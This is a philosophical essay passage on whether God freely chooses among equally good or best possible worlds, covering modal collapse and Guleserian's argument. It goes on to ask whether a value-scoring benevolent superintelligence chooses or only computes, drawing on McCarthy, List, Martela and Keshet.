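Paul Draper suggests that God's choice expresses his character or individuality. Two equally skilled composers will set the same poem differently without either making a mistake or choosing at random, and each setting reveals something about its composer.

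The last three proposals explain more than picking does, but they raise the question of whether God could have had different preferences, found other features impressive or had another character. If he could not, and these things determine his choice, he could not have made another world. If he could, he seems to be the way he is by chance. A preference that God might have lacked is also hard to reconcile with Aquinas's doctrine of simplicity, on which nothing in God could have been otherwise.

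Pruss raised a similar difficulty in 2010 against compatibilist accounts of human choice. He distinguishes how good a reason is from how strongly it moves someone. A greedy man may know that a life matters more than his property and still care more about his property. Pruss argues that people are at the mercy of something that is not rational if the reason that moves them most strongly always determines what they do. He imagines an agent who selects A or B at random. If a new law of nature made the agent select A, the selection would no longer be random, but the agent would have no more control than before.

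The same could be said of a preference that God simply finds in himself. Pruss could answer that God is impressed by the merits of every good world, without this determining which one he makes. God would then still have alternatives, but his being impressed by this world would no longer explain why he chose it over the others, since they impressed him too.

### Wierenga's objection

Edward Wierenga thinks that freedom to choose among equally good worlds is not worth having. If God must choose one of the best worlds, and they are all equally good, then "God is free only when it does not matter what he does", and he might as well choose blindly. Rowe agreed. Because Wierenga holds the source view, he does not conclude that God is unfree.

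Kittle replies that a choice between equally valuable things can still matter. There may be several kinds of value, such as aesthetic, moral and experiential, and worlds with the same total could contain different amounts of each. Suppose a couple can adopt either of two children and would care equally well for either. Their choice greatly affects the family they will have, even though the total amount of good is the same either way.

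The example also helps answer an objection Rowe raised against Adams. Rowe argued that if God's grace ignores merit, it cannot guide God in selecting a world, so God is "reduced to playing dice". Kittle answers that love can ignore merit and still respond to what is valuable in a particular person. The couple adopt the girl because they can love her and give her what she needs, not because she deserves it more than the boy does. This is a good reason even though it also applied to the boy.

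Wierenga's objection therefore works for worlds that differ by a blade of grass, but not for worlds that differ in what is good about them. Rowe adds that if God existing alone is not among the best options, God must create something, although Skrzypek's argument would block this conclusion. Rowe's remaining complaint, which is harder to answer, is that anyone who says God can choose only among unsurpassable worlds must believe that no world could be better than the actual one, with all its evil.

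### How worse worlds become impossible

So far the worse worlds have been possibilities that God rejects. But if God could never choose them, it is unclear in what sense they are possible:

1. God exists in every possible world and is perfectly good in all of them.
2. In every possible world, God has chosen that world or at least allowed it to be actual.
3. A perfectly good God cannot choose or allow a world when a better one is available.
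4. So no possible world is worse than another that was available to God.

This is modal collapse. It is total if one world is better than all the others, because then only that world is possible, and it is "best" only in the trivial sense that there are no other possible worlds to compare it with. If several worlds are unsurpassable, the collapse is partial. God can still choose among those worlds, but no worse world is possible. Leibniz could call the excluded worlds possible in themselves, but God still could not create them.

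An endless series of better worlds does not avoid the problem entirely. The third step would then rule out every world, so people who believe in such a series usually require only that God's world be good enough. Bruce Langtry, for example, thinks God should settle for a world well above the point where it would be disappointing. But then God could not choose a world below that point, so all those worlds are impossible. Alvin Plantinga accepts a similar result, holding that every possible world is very good.

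Murphy's account weakens the third step. If God does not have to promote the well-being of creatures, many dull or unhappy worlds remain possible. But there is still no possible world in which God intends evil.

### Guleserian's argument from very bad worlds

The American philosopher Theodore Guleserian used this result against belief in God in 1983. Kraay (2011), in *Theism and Modal Collapse*, sets out the argument as a group of claims that cannot all be true. Slightly simplified, they are:

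1. In every possible world there is a God who is unsurpassable in power, knowledge and goodness.
2. In every possible world, God permits that world to be actual.
3. God permits only what it is morally acceptable for him to permit.
4. At least one possible world is bad overall.
5. It is not morally acceptable for God to permit a bad world that he could prevent.

Guleserian thinks people should give up the first claim unless they have better reasons to keep it. He supports the fourth by building up a bad world in stages. It seems possible for an animal to live a life full of pain, and for a second and then a third to live such lives alongside it. By adding more, we reach a world whose only creatures are animals that suffer long bouts of agony and spend the few hours in between barely surviving. The argument assumes only that some possible worlds are too terrible for a good God to allow, which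 is much weaker than Rowe's assumption that God must do the best.

Laura Garcia and Paul Tidman reply that intuition supports God's existence about as well as it supports the possibility of bad worlds, so each side may reasonably keep its own view. Kraay finds this odd, because if two equally well-informed people disagree and both admit that the evidence is evenly balanced, they ought to suspend judgement.

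Thomas Morris rejects the fourth claim. He holds that God sets the limits of what is possible, so very bad worlds only seem possible to people who have not taken God into account. Kraay considers this a weakness of the view, because we can easily describe such worlds and find no contradiction in them. Paul Sheehy adds that anyone who thinks they are impossible must explain why they are so easy to conceive.

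Michael Almeida rejects the fifth claim instead. A lifeguard who can save either of two drowning swimmers, but not both, is not to blame when one of them drowns. Almeida thinks God is in a similar position. God could prevent the suffering in any given world, but could not ensure that no possible world is bad, and in each bad world God permits what happens. Kraay replies that lifeguards do not create the situations they face, whereas God is supposed to have made everything. On Almeida's view, no amount of pointless suffering would count against God's goodness, and creatures in unrelieved agony might still owe God thanks.

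### Kraay's multiverse

Kraay accepts total modal collapse and tries to make it less alarming. A possible world might contain many universes, each with its own space and time and no causal connection to the rest. Kraay argues that God would create every universe worth creating and no others. Any other collection would leave out a worthwhile universe or include an unworthy one, so this multiverse is the single best world and the only possible one.

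It seems to follow that nobody could have lived differently. Kraay suggests that statements about what could have happened may really be about other universes. "She could have been a pianist" would be true because someone relevantly like her is a pianist in another universe. He concedes that he has not shown that this works for all such statements. He also concedes that universes full of misery remain impossible on his view.

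In *Against the Theistic Multiverse*, Uckelman argues that Kraay has only moved the difficulties from worlds to universes, and that, restated for universes, they undermine his claim that just one collection is best. Even if he can answer her, his proposal does not give God alternatives. It makes sense of the idea that a universe might have been different, but God still could not have created a different collection of universes, or no universes at all.

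### Options that God could never take

In *God's Impossible Options*, Pearce (2021) thinks that something can be impossible and still be one of God's options. He calls something an agent's option if the agent takes account of the reasons for or against it and its happening depends on the agent's choice. Running ninety miles in an hour is not an option for Pearce, because his body cannot do it. But if he knows that a cup contains bleach, he may be unable to bring himself to drink it, given his state of mind. Drinking it is still an option in his sense, because the reasons against it are why he refrains.

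Pearce applies this to the idea of innocent people suffering in hell. He argues that such suffering is impossible only because God necessarily chooses to prevent it, and that God does so because of the reasons against it. We could not explain the impossibility this way if something had to be possible to count as an option.

Pearce's account improves on Leibniz's talk of worlds possible in themselves, because it gives God's judgement a role in ruling them out. But Pearce claims only that having an option is necessary for being free to take it, and allows that it may not be sufficient. Someone who thinks freedom requires alternatives will object that God could never have taken these options. The account fits much better with the view that freedom is responsiveness to reasons.

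It also raises a problem for another of Almeida's arguments, which was meant to show that God has alternatives and can coexist with evil. Almeida reasons that if creatures can be free to do wrong, it must be possible for some of them to do wrong, so there are possible worlds that contain wrongdoing, and God could make one actual. Pearce replies that if God can be free to do what is impossible, perhaps creatures can be too, and they might then be free to do wrong even if no possible world contained any wrongdoing.

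Believers who accept this can no longer say that God had to risk evil to make free creatures. Pearce thinks they then face a problem of evil that Almeida's argument does nothing to remove. If a greatest possible being exists and necessarily rejects bad worlds, this world seems as if it should have been impossible.

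## Would a benevolent superintelligence choose or only compute?

Pearce's God has options that he could never take because the reasons against them are decisive. Engineers might one day build a machine in a similar position. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, works in three steps:

1. It lists the actions open to it and predicts what would follow from each.
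2. It scores each predicted outcome by a fixed set of benevolent values.
3. It carries out the action with the highest score.

Imagine this scoring machine controls the only shipment of a vaccine. Sending it to a crowded port scores 10 and sending it to a remote farming region scores 7, so the machine sends it to the port. Whether the machine chose the port depends on how many outputs its values permit, whether selecting the highest score counts as choosing, and whether the values are its own.

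### How many outputs the values permit

The machine can face the same three situations as God: a single best option, a tie for best, or an endless series of better options. In the last case, its third step would never finish, so its makers would have to add a rule for stopping at an option that is good enough.

The makers could also give the machine values that permit any action scoring 5 or more, but still program it to choose the highest-scoring action. Sending the vaccine to the farms would then be permissible, but the machine would never use the permission, like Wilson's father with his bedtime stories.

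The machine avoids modal collapse because its values, unlike God's goodness, are not necessary. Its makers could have installed others, so in some possible world the same machine sends the vaccine to the farms. But that possibility doesn't make the machine any freer, just as having good eyesight in other possible worlds doesn't enable Ray to see in this one.

### McCarthy's two stages

John McCarthy, an American computer scientist who helped to found AI research, thought that even a fully deterministic machine could have a simple kind of free will. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out its possible actions and their consequences, and then does whichever action has the consequences it prefers. McCarthy writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*. With two possible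 actions, the rule is:

- If the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), it does *a*₁.
- Otherwise, it does *a*₂.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after another, and who always prefers more money, so he takes the first action. But the process that leads him to it has to represent the outcome of the second action, which will never happen. McCarthy argues that a deterministic process can use a non-deterministic theory, one that gives the result of each action without determining which action occurs.

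For McCarthy, whether a system has this kind of free will depends on how it works inside, not on how it behaves. A noughts and crosses program has it if it compares its possible moves, but not if it looks up each position in a finished table, even if the moves are exactly the same. Similarly, a blink reflex doesn't count, but weighing the risk to one's eyes before deciding whether to push through some bushes does. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly defines agency as the ability to model the consequences of one's possible actions, and allows that artificial systems can have it.

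The scoring machine therefore has free will in McCarthy's sense, but a copy that looked up its makers' answer to every situation in a table would not. McCarthy wrote about people, animals and machines, so applying his account to God is an inference. Like the table, Aquinas's God does not go through options one after another, but he knows what each world would be like and why one is better than another, whereas the table contains only answers. God therefore seems to pass McCarthy's test too.

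McCarthy also notes that people often discard options with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest. Someone asked about a discarded option may reply that they could do it but "really can't". An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), has the heading "I can, but I won't" and treats free will as a matter of degree.

Rowe's objection to Clarke applies here. The scoring machine can send the shipment to the farms, in the sense that the trucks would go there if it gave the order. But its rule could never select that order while the port scores higher. On McCarthy's account, the machine responds to reasons, but the account doesn't show that it has a real ability to do otherwise.

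### List's test

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks that free will does require alternatives. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different things it could do.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Without the intention to vote yes, for example, a committee member would not have raised her arm, and with the same intention in similar circumstances she would have raised it again.

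List argues that a deterministic program could still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one output can follow from the exact state of every circuit, but many different circuit states fit the same beliefs and desires, so several outputs may be possible given only what the system believes and wants. List holds that the level of beliefs and desires is the one that matters, for people as well as machines.

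This reply works less well for the scoring machine than for people. A woman might order tea one day and coffee the next even though her beliefs and tastes haven't changed. But whenever one score is the highest, the machine's predictions, values and rule allow only one output, so describing it as an agent rules out the alternatives just as firmly as describing its circuits does.

List could answer with his treatment of Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered this a free act even though Luther had no alternative. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't willing to do. That is plausible for people, who can abandon their values, but not for a machine with fixed values or, if we extend List's test to God, for a God who is good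 by nature. List's answer therefore doesn't help in the case of such a God, just as the words "continuing to be good" didn't help Clarke.

List also argues that explaining an action by the agent's goals presupposes other options. When we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop, we are asking why it kept going *rather than* stopping. By that standard God has alternatives, since saying that God made this world because it is the best means comparing it with others. But God may be no more able to choose these alternatives than the worlds Leibniz calls possible in themselves.

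McCarthy thinks chess computers have free will because they compare moves. List disagrees, because we can explain a chess computer equally well as a device that goes from each position to a fixed next one. He would make an exception for a system too complex to explain this way in practice, and a superintelligence would presumably qualify.

McCarthy's view seems better on this point, because whether a system compares options does not depend on how hard the system is to explain. In the March 2025 version of his paper, List accepts that a good explanation in terms of agency can be evidence of a real capacity, not just a convenient way of talking. If so, a simpler explanation of the chess computer would not show that it lacks that capacity. List also admits in a note that the rival explanation may not eliminate choice if it has to mention the computer's goals.

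In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela (2025) applies List's conditions to agents that combine a large language model, a program trained to continue text, with memory and planning. He discusses Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to attribute to them goals, alternatives and intentions that guide what they do. He calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate, and he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

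The drone example also shows that this kind of free will does not depend on being good. If the scoring machine chooses, then a machine that scored the same options by cruel values would choose too.

### Is computing the opposite of choosing?

When a doctor compares two treatments, she takes in information about each and settles on one. If her brain does this by computing, she both computes and chooses, although people who say that a machine only computes usually imply that humans do something else. List quotes Dennett's remark that "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else", where the robots are our cells.

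So describing a machine as computing does not show that it isn't choosing. A pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 is not choosing, but it also has no goal and compares no options. The scoring machine does compare options, so anyone who denies that it chooses has to say what else is missing.

Joseph Keshet, of the Technion in Israel, offers an answer for language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues roughly as follows:

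1. Only an agent whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To have commitments, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So they lack the free will that responsibility requires.

Keshet compares language models to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models likewise reproduce statistical patterns in text. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding.

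This argument depends on the claim that nothing means anything to the machine. It cannot rest on determinism or computation alone, because Keshet accepts that a free act can have causes if the agent responds to reasons. The example of the promises does not fit the scoring machine either, because the machine's fixed values would give the same verdict every time.

That claim is harder to assess. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. This suggests the models represent more than patterns of words. But a thermometer also reliably tracks temperature, and the finding doesn't show that anything matters to a model.

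The scoring machine may really differ from God here, although Keshet doesn't make this comparison. God, as believers understand him, loves the creatures he benefits. If the machine cared about nobody, it would spread benefits much as Dionysius's sun spreads light, even if its calculations were perfect.

### Adding chance

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next, and the program then usually draws one at random based on those probabilities. Developers can make the program always pick the most likely one instead, or adjust a setting called temperature to make unlikely ones come up more or less often.

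Suppose the scoring machine worked this way and sent the vaccine to the port nine times out of ten and to the farms the tenth time. It could then do otherwise, but only by doing something worse for no reason. Keshet concludes that randomness makes the choice undetermined but doesn't make the machine its author. It would also be strange if developers could make a machine free just by changing its sampling temperature.

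Chance is more useful when two ports tie at 10, but then it determines only the port. If the machine chooses anything here, it chooses to send the vaccine without further delay.

### The Kantian objection

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens challenged machine ethics, the field that tries to build robots that behave morally. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sets out the challenge and replies to it. Tonkens takes from Kant the idea that a moral agent must be both rational and free, and argues that machine ethicists cannot win:

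1. They want a robot that always acts morally, not one that merely can.
2. The rules programmed into such a robot would settle everything it did, so it would not be free.
3. If they did build a free robot, they would be treating it merely as a means to their own ends, which Kant's ethics forbids.
4. So they either fail to build a Kantian moral agent or do wrong in building one.

Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. White agrees that such a robot is only a tool, but rejects the third step and argues that morality requires people to create fully autonomous machines.

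*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that a robot could be a genuine moral agent only if it could act immorally, because otherwise the moral law would never be an "ought" for it. Nobody could morally want to build such a robot, so people should want robots that only simulate morality. The paper then asks why we should want anything different for human beings. It concludes that Kant assumed humans are fallen creatures, and so let religious doctrine into an ethics he meant to derive from reason alone.

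That comparison with religion comes from the paper, but another follows from Kant's account of the holy will, which is under no "ought" and cannot do wrong, but is still free. If Kant is right, a machine's inability to do wrong does not prove that it is unfree. A Kantian who thinks the machine is unfree has to argue instead that its law comes from someone else. Fedotova (2023) makes this objection in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, arguing that an AI does not act morally and freely if a human being determines what it does.

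### Whose values are they?

*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes machines that act in line with human values from artificial moral agents that would share them. In both cases, the values would come from people. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says developers who instruct an AI to behave in a certain way pass on their own moral convictions to it. He thinks an AI needs a moral compass from the start, and needs it more as its freedom grows.

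The source view therefore seems to treat God and the machine differently. The argument is an inference from what defenders of that view say about God and human beings:

1. An agent is free if its action comes from the agent and from nothing outside it.
2. The makers installed the values that settle what the machine does.
3. So the machine's actions come partly from outside it.
4. Nobody gave God his goodness.
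5. So God can be free in this way and the machine cannot, even if both always do the best.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a related objection to List. It draws on the American philosopher Robert Kane's view that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. It argues that a goal that developers wrote is not the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. It also says that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride.

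If freedom requires being able to revise one's goals, then neither the machine nor Aquinas's God would be free, since that God necessarily wills his own goodness and could never adopt another ultimate end. Anyone who thinks God is free but the machine is not should therefore appeal to where each one's values came from, not to whether it can change them.

People did not give themselves their first values either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things have inherent values because they produce their own components and natural selection has shaped them to survive, grow and reproduce, while an AI has only acquired preferences because its designers and users supply its goals. But natural selection is also external to the individual, so this distinction does not show that people meet the source view's requirement. It would also be an odd test to apply to God, who has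 no need to keep himself alive and no evolutionary history.

According to Timpe, human beings make their characters their own through undetermined choices. The scoring machine cannot do this because its values are fixed. Its makers could let it rewrite those values, but if it used its original values to decide on the changes, its makers would still be the source of the new ones. If nothing determined the changes, the makers could no longer be sure that it would stay benevolent.

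A variation on Bonnie Chance challenges the whole argument. Suppose an exact duplicate of the machine came into existence without a cause. The source view seems to imply that the duplicate is free and the original is not, though both compare the same options and send the vaccine to the port for the same reason. People who find that absurd can make responsiveness to reasons the test of freedom instead. The same verdict would then apply to the machine, its duplicate and God, provided the machines really understand their reasons.

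A defender of the source view can reply that the original machine's goodness depends on its makers' wisdom, since it would have followed cruel values just as reliably if they had installed them. God's goodness doesn't depend on anyone else's wisdom. This difference is real, but it is less clear that it concerns freedom. A pupil who learned to reason from a good teacher might have learned badly from a poor one, but we usually still consider the pupil's thinking to be the pupil's own.

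The machine is much like Morriston's alphas. Timpe denies that the alphas are responsible for their good acts, so he should say the same of the machine. Talbott would find it hard to deny freedom to a machine that could really reason, since he grants freedom to Suzie Determined on that condition.

The answer affects who deserves blame and thanks. Keshet holds that people remain responsible for what language models do, and *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* warns that developers could escape blame by saying that the system decided. Martela thinks that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI. If the vaccine saves the port, the people there can at least thank the superintelligence's makers, who could have given it worse values. Believers have no such maker to thank, because nobody gave God his goodness.
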